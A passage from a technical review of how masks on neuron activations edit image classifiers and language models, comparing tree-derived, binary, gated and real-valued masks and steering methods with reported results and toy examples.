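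This kind of leak is unsurprising given the mask's design. In the tree, the neurons that separate airliners from warplanes matter only for images that reach the node where the two classes split. The network has no such node, so the mask adds a constant to the neurons that favour "warplane" for every image, including those of huskies and goldfish. This can change the prediction for any image whose original class won narrowly.

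The examples also favour the method, which works only for classes whose leaves share a parent. Hada and colleagues point out that such classes tend to look alike. Their trees appear to group the photographs by background as much as by object. For example, the bald eagle is in the same branch as the killer whale and the ships. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a mask could make a classifier label airliners as lions without changing its other predictions.

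The mask that turns 9 into 4 does not meet the method's condition that class k₁, here 9, should have a single leaf. The LeNet5 tree has two leaves for 9, one next to a leaf for 4 and the other next to a leaf for 2. A mask at the parent of the neighboring 9 and 4 leaves cannot redirect nines that reach the other 9 leaf. Hada and colleagues mention no special difficulty with this mask, perhaps because most nines reach the leaf next to the 4.

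### How precise the evidence is

Hada and colleagues report nearly all these results as colour plots of confusion matrices, with blue for 0 and yellow for 1. They give no table of success rates for the masks or of predictions that changed by mistake. Each row of a VGG16 test matrix represents about 200 images, so four images change a cell by two percentage points, which is hard to see in a colour plot. "Worked for every class" therefore means that every plot looks right, but the masks could still fail on a few per cent of images.

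Hada warns on a personal web page that many of the figures in the journal version have wrong labels and that the preprint has the correct ones.

The number of neurons is also uncertain. Hada and colleagues report about 200 for VGG16 and 40 for LeNet5 in their results section, but in a passage on making the masks harder to detect, they say that the masks set only about 10 to 40 activations to 0 or 1. The LeNet5 figure fits that range, but the VGG16 figure is five times the upper limit. They don't explain the difference. The lower count may refer to masks for a single node, since a mask for a whole path combines several of those. The figure of 200 is safer for VGG16 because it refers to that network by name and appears in both versions of the paper.

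The masks worked slightly better on training images than on test images. Some loss is normal because the tree learned from the training images, but the gap is small, which is evidence that the masks use something general about the network.

### Masks from other models

To test whether the sparse oblique tree was necessary or any simple model of the activations would do, Hada and colleagues trained two alternatives on the same VGG16 activations and built "all to class k" masks from them. One was a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations and picks the highest. The other was the large axis-aligned tree from the CART algorithm.

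| Model | Sparsity | Training error | Test error | "All to class k" masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | uses 1,366 activations | 0% | 7.91% | worked for all 16 classes |
| Linear classifier, no penalty | uses all 8,192 activations | 0.52% | 8.04% | none reported |
| Linear classifier, ℓ1 penalty | about 83%, similar to the tree | 1.12% | 9.84% | failed for all 16 classes |
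| CART tree | uses 619 activations | 1.97% | 21.24% | failed |

The sparse linear classifier's failure is more interesting than CART's, which is unsurprising because CART's tree is a poor model of the network. The linear classifier's error rate is only about two percentage points higher than the oblique tree's, yet its masks failed for every class. Evidently, a model can predict the classes fairly well from the activations without identifying neurons that control the network's output.

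These failures are also evidence against the suspicion that any mask with large enough constants would force a class. The strength of that evidence depends on details that Hada and colleagues don't report, such as how many neurons the failed masks changed and what constants they added. For example, a single path through the CART tree tests at most 54 neurons, so a mask for one path would change far fewer neurons than the 200 changed by the masks that worked.

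The comparison may also disadvantage CART because Node-Mask assumes a bias of zero, but the threshold at an axis-aligned node will usually be above zero. Setting the activation to zero sends every input to the low side. Sending every input to the high side requires adding a constant at least as large as the threshold, and the small constant in the original recipe may not be enough.

### Rotating the activations

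As a control on the activations themselves, Hada and colleagues blended them by replacing z with z′ = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. If the next layer multiplied z by a weight matrix W, it can multiply z′ by WQ⁻¹ and get the same result. A decision node can adjust its weights in a similar way, so with no sparsity penalty, the tree on the blended activations had the same error as the tree on the original ones.

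As the penalty λ increased, the tree used gradually fewer neurons on the original activations. On the rotated activations, it used all of them over a wide range of λ, then suddenly dropped to 335 at λ = 45, and its test error rose to 11.34%.

The produce classifier showed with two neurons why this matters for any mask, however one builds it. In the general case, deleting neuron j of the original network by way of the rotated activations requires the change

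z̄′ = (I − qⱼqⱼᵀ) z′

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and qⱼ is column j of Q. Almost every entry of the matrix qⱼqⱼᵀ is non-zero, so each new value depends on nearly all the old ones, and no mask can make this change. For the particular Q that Hada and colleagues used, deleting a neuron with activation 1 alters each rotated value by at most about 0.016. A single deletion becomes thousands of tiny changes, and their sizes depend on the image.

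Rotation also breaks Node-Mask's assumption that activations are nonnegative, because Q has entries of both signs and can make the rotated activations negative. Hada and colleagues measured only the trees and ran no masks on the rotated activations, so the failure of masking in that setting is a well-founded inference.

VGG16's architecture rules out many rotations before training starts. The cut comes after a ReLU, which never outputs the negative values that the rotated vectors can contain, and a convolutional layer cannot mix distant positions the way Q does. They conclude that the sparse grouping must come from the training algorithm or its objective because VGG16 could have learned mixed activations instead, but these architectural limits make that conclusion too strong.

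Research on language models gives some reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are additional trained networks, to translate a model's activations into more interpretable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the original neurons in the model's fully connected blocks are just as sparse a set of units. They did not build masks from trees, so their result is evidence about the precondition for masking, not about the method.

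### Missing controls

The similar results from five random starts make a lucky tree an unlikely explanation, but Hada and colleagues did not retrain the network itself.

The results also don't include random masks of the same size. Still, chance is not a plausible explanation for the "all to class k" results. Sixteen masks each produced the intended class, and a random mask that forced some class would force the intended one only about once in 16 attempts.

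The lack of a random-mask control matters more for the selective goals. If deleting 200 random neurons and adding the same constants to others moved as many bystanders, the leak into k₂ would be an ordinary effect of disturbing the layer. If it moved far fewer, the leak would come from the particular neurons the tree picked. A random mask would also show how many images leave class k under any disturbance of that size, which is the baseline for judging "none to class k".

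### Later work

A search found only one extension, by the same group. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied masks to their LeNet-5 clothing classifier, trained on the Fashion-MNIST data set. These masks had a different aim, which was to test whether the network could still recognise the classes below a chosen decision node if they kept the neurons with non-zero weights at that node and deleted the others.

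Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán show six confusion matrices and conclude that the masked network can classify only certain classes, and that a small fraction of its activations therefore drives its decisions. The chosen nodes have between 20 and 104 non-zero weights, so the masks deleted roughly three quarters or more of the layer's 400 activations. That is a much harsher edit than the 200-neuron masks on VGG16. A network that has lost so many activations might predict only a few classes whichever neurons it kept. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would test this, but they report no such comparison and no success rates.

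The search found no replication by another group and no use of tree-derived masks on a ResNet, a transformer or another newer design. In October 2025 slides, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán still list probing large language models with sparse oblique trees as future work.

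## Binary masks that switch neurons off

A binary mask multiplies each neuron's activation by zero or one, so it amounts to a list of neurons to switch off. The tree-derived masks contain such a list, but they also add constants to the neurons they keep. Most researchers who study single neurons switch off the listed neurons and leave the rest unchanged. They still have to choose a value for each switched-off neuron, because the next layer needs an input from it.

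### What replaces the removed activation

If m is the binary mask and c holds the replacement values, the masked activations are

z̄ = m ⊙ z + (1 − m) ⊙ c

A neuron with m = 1 keeps its activation, and a neuron with m = 0 outputs c instead. In the earlier notation, the multiplicative mask is m and the additive mask is (1 − m) ⊙ c. There are four common choices for c:

- **Zero ablation** uses 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs.
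- **Resample ablation** uses the neuron's activation on another input, drawn at random for each run.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that keeps the masked network's predictions as close as possible, on average, to the original ones.

Zero, mean and optimal ablation are fixed masks. Resample ablation is not, because c changes from run to run.

The choice can reverse the conclusion about a neuron. One example is switching off neuron 3, whose activation is the chili logit, for the nine pieces of produce in the confusion matrix example. Before masking, the neuron outputs 1, 0 and 3 for the apples, 1, 2 and 0 for the bananas, and 3, 5 and 1 for the chilis. The loss gap in the table is the average KL divergence between the original and masked probabilities, a standard measure that is zero when they are identical.

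| Replacement | c | Fixed mask? | Predictions unchanged | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | yes | 6 of 9 | 0.216 |
| mean | 1.78 | yes | 9 of 9 | 0.049 |
| resample | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 | no | 8.1 of 9 on average | 0.156 |
| optimal | 1.93 | yes | 9 of 9 | 0.048 |

Zero ablation of neuron 3 makes all three logits zero for every chili, so the classifier has no basis for choosing a class and the neuron looks essential. Mean ablation leaves every prediction unchanged, which suggests that the neuron is dispensable. For the predicted class, this is closer to the truth, because neurons 1 and 2 already identify the apples and bananas, and a constant chili score is enough to classify the remaining items. The neuron still affects confidence. Mean ablation lowers the probability of "chili" for the largest chili from 98.7% to 74.7%.

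### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last method in the table. The paper distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers need, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training. Zero ablation of neuron 3 spoofs the classifier, because a zero there normally means the input is clearly an apple or a banana.

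They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant. In the table, for example, the gap for resampling is the weighted average of the gaps for its five possible constants, which range from 0.049 at c = 2 to 0.473 at c = 5. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value averaged, so some constant always does at least as well.

Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They removed one attention head or one fully connected block at a time. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson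 attribute the excess under the other three to spoofing. On that reading, nearly nine tenths of the importance that zero ablation gives a typical component comes from the inserted zero rather than the lost information.

No formula gives the optimal constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, does the same. The optimal constant also depends on which other components are off, so one would have to refit it for every candidate list.

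For text, many researchers prefer counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value c from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. This reduces spoofing, but it makes c depend on the input. The edit is therefore not a fixed mask, and it may pass on information it was meant to remove.

Optimal ablation is useful for measuring what a neuron contributes, but forcing a new prediction may require a constant that spoofs the later layers toward that prediction.

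### Removing units from image classifiers

The best-known ablation studies of image classifiers removed units by setting their activations to zero. A unit was a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole filter in a convolutional layer. Removing a filter switches it off at every position in the image, whereas the VGG16 masks of Hada and colleagues could mask each position separately.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, a, with its average on all the others, b:

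(a − b) / (a + b)

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. It was a poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit would do. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

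Morcos and colleagues also found that replacing units with their means did more harm than replacing them with zeros, the reverse of the result in GPT-2. Which replacement does less harm therefore appears to depend on the network. Both results are consistent with the proof, which concerns only the optimal constant. They may differ because ReLU neurons commonly output zero, while attention heads rarely do. The measurements also differ, since Morcos and colleagues tracked accuracy as they removed more and more filters.

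Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance hides the damage. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on 365 kinds of places, then removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had 200 validation photographs, so the drop on youth hostels is 46 photographs, too many to put down to chance, yet it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. They also found that a unit's selectivity, which had failed to predict overall damage, did predict its largest effect on any single class.

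Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of units. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of places, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed performance on the training images. They then removed groups of units, without retraining, and measured the effect on separate images. They defined class accuracy as accuracy at telling the class from all others on a balanced set, so guessing gives 50%.

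| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

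For someone who wants the network to stop predicting "ski resort", this is a strong result from 20 mask entries, but more than half of the accuracy loss fell on other classes. Overall accuracy dropped by 0.7 points, and losing one of the 365 classes completely can lower it by at most 0.27 points.

*NeurFlow* (2025) identifies groups of neurons that represent a class's main concepts in image classifiers. Masking such a group in one late layer of the GoogLeNet network reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking random neurons in that layer had a minimal effect. Zhou and colleagues had already found that removing random units made a negligible difference. These comparisons show that the choice of neurons matters as well as the number. The tree-derived masks were not compared with random ones.

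### Searching among 2^F lists

A layer with F neurons has 2^F binary masks. There are about 118 billion ways to choose four neurons out of 1,300, so trying every combination is impractical even for small sets of neurons.

The shortcut that takes the least compute is the ranking that Bau and colleagues used, which needs one trial per neuron. However, it underrates redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same evidence and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both rank at the bottom, even though removing them together might stop the classifier from recognizing the class.

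Greedy search removes the neuron whose loss lowers accuracy most, tests all the remaining neurons again with that one gone, and repeats. Choosing 10 neurons out of 512 this way takes 5,075 trials. Zhou and colleagues found that class accuracy fell by about 28% after 5 greedy removals and by more than 40% after 10. Retesting can show that a neuron matters once its duplicate is gone, but removing either one alone does little damage, so the selection rule doesn't favor removing the first.

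A search can instead remove whatever a prediction does not need. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) do this for vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same design as language models. They use 128 photographs per class and replace each removed value with one from a copy of the photograph that has the main object painted out. Their method cuts connections instead of neurons, and the replacement values differ for each photograph, so the result is not a fixed mask.

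### Learning the list by gradient descent

A third approach adjusts all the mask's entries at once by gradient descent. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, but each entry is a switch that is either on or off. Researchers usually solve this by drawing the entries from the Hard Concrete distribution during training. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced this distribution to remove weights and neurons while training a network. To build a mask, one freezes the network and trains only the switches, or gates.

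Each neuron j has a trainable number log αⱼ, which makes its gate more likely to be open the higher it is. A fixed temperature β controls how strongly the gate values cluster near 0 and 1. At each training step:

1. **Sample.** Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log αⱼ) / β). The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
2. **Stretch.** Compute 1.2s − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
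3. **Clip.** Turn negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The result is the gate.

With log αⱼ = 1 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.05 gives a gate of exactly 0, u = 0.3 gives 0.59, and u = 0.8 gives exactly 1. Without the stretch, the gate would never be exactly 0 or 1. Draws that give a gate between 0 and 1 provide the gradient used to adjust log αⱼ.

To keep the list of active neurons short, training adds a penalty for the expected number of open gates. The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

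σ(log αⱼ − β log(0.1/1.1))

In the example, this probability is 90%. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of these probabilities. Unlike the ℓ1 penalty in the mimic tree, this penalty counts entries without shrinking them.

Rounding each gate to 0 or 1 after training, usually at a threshold of 0.5, may make the mask behave differently from the one that training optimized. Suppose neuron 1 of the produce classifier ends up with a gate of 0.4 and a replacement value of zero. The apple with z = (2, 0, 1) then has an apple logit of 1.6 and a chili logit of 1, so the classifier still labels it an apple. Rounding sets the gate to 0, which changes the label to chili. Louizos and colleagues avoid this problem by not rounding. Their final gate for log αⱼ = 1 would be 0.78, so their mask is fine for pruning but is not binary.

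*Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* avoids this gap by keeping the mask binary throughout training. Its method stores a continuous score for each mask entry and runs the network with that score cut to 0 or 1 at a threshold. The gradient computation ignores the cut, and Louizos and colleagues point out that the resulting gradients are biased.

### Five neurons that change a verb

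De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, learned the list and the replacement values together. Their network was an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time, with 1,300 hidden neurons. The goal was to make it prefer a plural verb where it had preferred a singular one, or the reverse. Training minimized the probability of the word the model preferred divided by the probability of the other form. De Cao and colleagues limited the number of replaced neurons and also the expected number of fractional entries, which narrows the rounding gap. (In their notation, a 1 marks a replaced neuron.)

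Replacing 5 neurons at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases. When the mask replaced one set of neurons at every word, it succeeded in 99.3% of cases with an average of 3.3 neurons. In a second task, the masks switched the pronoun after the name of a profession between "he" and "she" in 95.8% of cases, using 5.7 neurons at a single word.

Switching these neurons off would not be enough, because the two directions need different constants. In the version that acts at every word, neuron 776 is set to −1.00 for a singular verb and 0.52 for a plural one. An earlier study that removed neurons one at a time had found neurons 776 and 988. The learned masks include both, along with neurons 79 and 498, which appeared in all 25 runs. The earlier study missed 79 and 498, although setting them to learned constants may have given them an influence that setting them to zero would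 not.

De Cao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. They report that it made little difference, which they take as a sign that the neurons are specialized. The penalty did make little difference when the edit was applied at a single word. But for number agreement with the edit at every word, their results table shows that the penalty cut the average KL divergence from 0.208 to 0.075 while success barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.3%, so much of the damage to other predictions was avoidable.

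They also compared the Hard Concrete with REINFORCE, a general method that estimates gradients from the results of random trials. Across 25 runs, the Hard Concrete reached 92.3% with 4.3 neurons in half an hour. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% with 6 neurons.

### Masks on weights compared with masks on activations

The same learning methods work for weight masks, which can cut individual connections. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, a weight mask has n² entries and an activation mask has n.

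*Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* tests whether the extra freedom helps. The first task was to judge whether a film review is positive without relying on the film's genre. In the training data, 85% of reviews were either positive reviews of dramas or negative reviews of horror films, so a model could often predict sentiment from genre. In the test data, genre and sentiment were unrelated. The masks covered the last six layers of BERT and were trained together with a new classification layer, while BERT's weights stayed fixed. The paper measures leakage by how accurately a small additional network predicts the unwanted attribute from the masked model's output, where chance is 50%. A second experiment used the same approach to identify toxic tweets without relying on the author's race.

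| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Genre leakage | Toxicity accuracy | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight masks | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| activation masks | 88.0% | 79.0% | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 87.5% | 85.5% | 70.4% | 93.0% |

Activation masks did the main task at least as well as weight masks but leaked more, probably because one neuron can carry both attributes. A weight mask can cut the connections that use the neuron for genre and keep the ones that use it for sentiment, while an activation mask has to keep or delete the whole neuron. Both kinds of mask leaked less than fine-tuning, which changed all of BERT's weights.

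### Learned masks in recent classifiers

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) is the largest recent test of binary masking in a frozen image classifier. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, a learned binary mask selects a part of a vision transformer that is enough to decide whether the whole network would predict that class. The mask covers 74,160 activations across all layers and replaces each one it removes with that activation's mean.

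A class needed 15.0% of the neurons on average, or about 11,000. This is far more than the 20 units for ski resorts, but the task is much harder because the mask removes activations in every layer. The masked networks agreed with the full network on about 90% of test images, while networks with random masks of the same size agreed on at most 68%.

Zhang's checks show how much such a count depends on the method. On 20 of the classes, using resampling instead of means raised the share to 19.8%. Quadrupling the penalty reduced it from 20.6% to 7.5%. The network also has normalization steps that rescale the activations, so deleting some of them amplifies the rest. Zhang limits this effect because a few amplified neurons could otherwise substitute for many. Zhang also trains the mask on the network's own decisions, because training on the true labels rewards correcting the network's mistakes and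 can produce a mask that follows rules the network does not use.

Another experiment supports the lists. Zhang deleted 70% of the network's weights, which badly harmed some classes, and then restored only the deleted weights in one class's mask. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' masks or from random places undid at most 42%.

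Language-model research gives more reason for caution. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used mean ablation to find small working parts of specially trained models. They acknowledge that mean ablation can produce unnatural activations and remove variation the model needs, and that their results fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results and found evidence that the extracted parts do not match what the models compute.

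Other recent work applies similar edits to classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird. *NeuronTune* (2025) zeroes the neurons tied to such cues but also retrains the last layer. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) changes no weights. On Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, its edit raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of images by up to 17.9 points. However, the edit suppresses directions that combine many neurons, which a mask on separate neurons cannot do.

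### What an on-off switch cannot do

A binary mask's main advantage is that anyone can check it. If the mask switches off 20 neurons, running the classifier 20 more times, with a different one of those neurons switched back on each time, shows which ones the effect depends on, although other neurons may compensate for a missing one. In a ReLU layer, zero ablation also gives each neuron a value it could have had without the mask.

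A binary mask either leaves a neuron fully on or cuts it off from its input, so it cannot amplify an activation, reverse its sign or partially weaken it. Suppose we want the produce classifier to call the apple at x = (5, 1) a chili without changing its predictions for the other eight items. Multiplying neuron 1 by 0.3 does this, giving that apple logits of 2.4 for apple and 3 for chili. Switching neuron 1 off cannot do this with any replacement value, because the constant must be above 0.5 to keep the apple at (3, 1) classified as an apple, and the classifier then calls the smallest chili an apple too.

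## Real-valued masks that scale neurons up or down

A real-valued mask can multiply an activation by any number, so it can partially weaken a neuron, amplify it or reverse its sign. Moving the multiplier gradually away from 1 also shows how strong an edit must be to change the prediction. Flovik plots curves of this kind for the image features he suppresses. Real values also allow more choice in the tree-derived masks, where a multiplier must move a node's score in the right direction but need not be 0 or 1.

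### An edit that no binary mask can make

Suppose a classifier sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. It has two hidden neurons, one for red and one for green, and their activations z are the logits for "ripe" and "unripe". A red tomato has z = (4, 1) and a half-green one has z = (3, 2), so the network classifies both as ripe. We want a stricter classifier that classifies the half-green tomato as unripe and the red one still as ripe.

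| Multipliers (red, green) | Half-green tomato | Red tomato |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 against 2, ripe | 4 against 1, ripe |
| (0, 1) | 0 against 2, unripe | 0 against 1, unripe |
| (1, 0) | 3 against 0, ripe | 4 against 0, ripe |
| (0, 0) | tie | tie |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 against 2, unripe | 2 against 1, ripe |
| (1, 2) | 3 against 4, unripe | 4 against 2, ripe |

The first four rows show every possible binary mask, and each one gives both tomatoes the same result. Multiplying the red neuron by 1/2, or by any other number between 1/4 and 2/3, puts the tomatoes in different classes. Doubling the green neuron produces the same two classes with more confidence. The classifier then gives the half-green tomato a 73% probability of being unripe, compared with 62% when the red neuron is halved.

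Replacing the red neuron's activation with 1.5 would also work, but that edit uses an additive mask, and someone has to find the constant. Some edits can't be made with any constant. Multiplying both neurons by −1 swaps every prediction, so the red tomato becomes unripe and a green one with z = (1, 4) becomes ripe. A constant replacing the red neuron's activation would have to be below 1 to swap the first prediction and above 4 to swap the second. Replacing the green neuron's activation with a constant has the same problem.

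### Training the multipliers

Logits change smoothly with a multiplier, so ordinary gradient descent can train it, without random gates and without rounding at the end. Let m be the red neuron's multiplier, and let the loss be the usual one for classifiers, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the two answers we want. At m = 1 the slope of the loss is

3σ(1) − 4σ(−3) ≈ 2.0

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first term comes from the half-green tomato, which the network still gets wrong, and it pushes m down. The second comes from the red tomato, which the network already gets right, so it pushes m up only weakly. One step of size 0.2 lowers m to 0.6, and both tomatoes then get the label we want.

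Training usually starts with every multiplier at 1, so the masked network is initially identical to the original. The starting point matters in large networks too. In *Scaling & Shifting Your Features*, Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained multipliers and additive constants throughout an image classifier. The classifier reached 93.99% accuracy when the multipliers started near 1, but 90.11% when they started near 0. Some of the runs that started near 0 did not converge.

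### Scaling compared with adding a vector

A multiplier can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the network has already computed, while an added vector can push the activations anywhere. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, tested whether scaling is enough. They did not scale separate neurons. One scalar in their method multiplies a whole vector of activations, such as everything that a layer's fully connected block outputs at one token (a word or piece of a word), so all the neurons in that vector share a multiplier. The two edits they compared are

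- scaling: h̃ = (1 + βα) h
- adding: h̃ = h + βv

where h is the original vector and h̃ the edited one. Training sets the scalar α or the steering vector v separately for each layer and token position. The strength β is the dial. At β = 0 nothing changes, at β = 1 the model should prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, and at β = −1 it should prefer the wrong one.

They used two artificial tasks. In one, the prompt falsely states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, and the model has to choose between "Berlin" and "Paris". In the other, it has to complete sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" with one of the two names. Training maximizes a weighted sum of three terms:

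- Effectiveness is highest when the preferred answer's logit beats the other's by a set margin, both at β = 1 and at β = −1. For evaluation the margin is zero, and the score is minus the average shortfall, so the best possible score is 0.
- Faithfulness is minus the KL divergence between the edited and original predictions for the next token.
- Minimality is minus the sum of the absolute values of the learned numbers, an ℓ1 penalty like the one in the mimic tree.

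The first two terms conflict to some extent because the KL divergence covers all possible next tokens, including the two answers whose probabilities the edit is supposed to change.

Scaling each vector by a single number takes far fewer learned values than editing its entries separately. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 activations, editing one vector per layer and token takes 912 scalars, compared with 1,459,200 vector entries. But each nonzero scalar changes all 1,600 activations in its vector, so learning fewer values doesn't mean editing fewer neurons.

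Stoehr and colleagues trained both kinds of edit on GPT-2 Small with many combinations of margin and term weights. They conclude that scaling performs comparably to steering vectors on effectiveness and faithfulness. About half of the combinations with the best trade-offs between those two goals used scaling, and the rest used vectors. Scaling accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality. The vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but lost much of that on the test prompts, which Stoehr and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

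The paper's own generalization test on the capitals task is less favourable to scaling. The table shows effectiveness, where 0 is best. The input-dependent version computes each scalar from the direction of the vector it multiplies.

| Edit | Training prompts | Test prompts | Prompts with a new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
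| input-dependent scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

On the test prompts, the scalars fell short by an average of 1.57 logits, about 13 times the vectors' shortfall, so their performance wasn't comparable. All three edits used the same training settings, which may have suited the vectors better. The vectors may also have disturbed other predictions more, but the table has no faithfulness scores to check this. For prompts with familiar wording, the table doesn't support the overfitting explanation, since the vectors lost only 0.06 between training and test. When the wording changed, however, they lost about two thirds of their lead over the plain scalars. Both edits are tied to token positions, and the new wording moved the important words.

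So "comparable" describes the best results over many settings, and the vectors were clearly stronger at the one setting in the table. But the scalars have an advantage as a description of the model. For a sentence that should end with "Tom", the learned scalars in GPT-2 XL amplified the activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and shrank those at "Anne". When Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the ranking of locations by change in length was almost identical each time (correlation 0.979), while the ranking by change in direction was much less stable (0.350). The largest models they studied had about 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

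### Scaling single neurons

The multipliers for single neurons don't have to come from gradient descent. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, set them with a formula to make language models less toxic. Their method, AURA, treats each neuron outside the attention blocks as a detector of toxic text. It takes the neuron's highest output on each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and calculates the AUROC, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Neurons above 0.5 get the multiplier

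m = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

and all others keep a multiplier of 1. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 therefore keeps 80% of its output, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%.

Suau and colleagues compared this method on MPT-7B with setting neurons to zero and with multiplying them all by the same number. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5.98 on Wikipedia before any edit.

| Edit | Neurons edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
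|---|---|---|---|
| zero | best number, found by search | 1.1 times lower | +0.06 |
| one shared multiplier | best number and multiplier, found by search | 2.3 times lower | +0.92 |
| AURA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times lower | +0.34 |
| zero | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not given | above 1,000 |
| one shared multiplier | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not given | above 1,000 |

The methods in the last three rows all edit the same neurons. Zeroing these neurons or scaling them all by the same factor ruins the model, but giving each neuron its own multiplier leaves the model almost as good at ordinary text as before. Using a shared multiplier on a smaller, well-chosen set reduced toxicity more than AURA did, but it also raised perplexity more and required a search over two settings. Scaling random neurons left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons also mattered.

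Partial suppression did not always outperform zeroing. On Mistral-7B, zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and added 0.54 to perplexity, while AURA cut it by a factor of 2.2 and added 0.72. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more on Llama 2 (by a factor of 2.9, against 1.7 for AURA), but it lowered scores on reasoning tests by about four percentage points, while AURA barely lowered them. Suau and colleagues suggest that the newer type of fully connected block in these models may be a reason, but they did not test this.

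AURA weakens a great many neurons and amplifies none. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUSteer, which can amplify activations as well as weaken them, and which changes at most 100 in the whole model. It runs the model on pairs of examples, one with a good response and one with a bad response, and counts how often each activation is higher for the good one. If an activation is usually higher for the good response, its multiplier is 1 + αr, where r is the share of pairs in which it is higher and α is the overall strength. If it is usually lower, its multiplier is 1 − αr, where r is the share of pairs in which it is lower.

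An experiment on Llama 2 with yes-or-no questions supports editing only a few activations. The unedited model answered 70.52% of the questions correctly. Steering a whole attention head of 128 activations raised this to 73.70% with the better of two existing methods. Scaling a single activation in that head raised it to 74.53%, and scaling four helpful ones raised it further. Adding two harmful activations to those four lowered accuracy. Feng and colleagues chose the single activation as the best of about 32 they tried, so part of its lead may be due to chance, but the difference between helpful and harmful activations is a good reason not to scale a whole vector by one multiplier.

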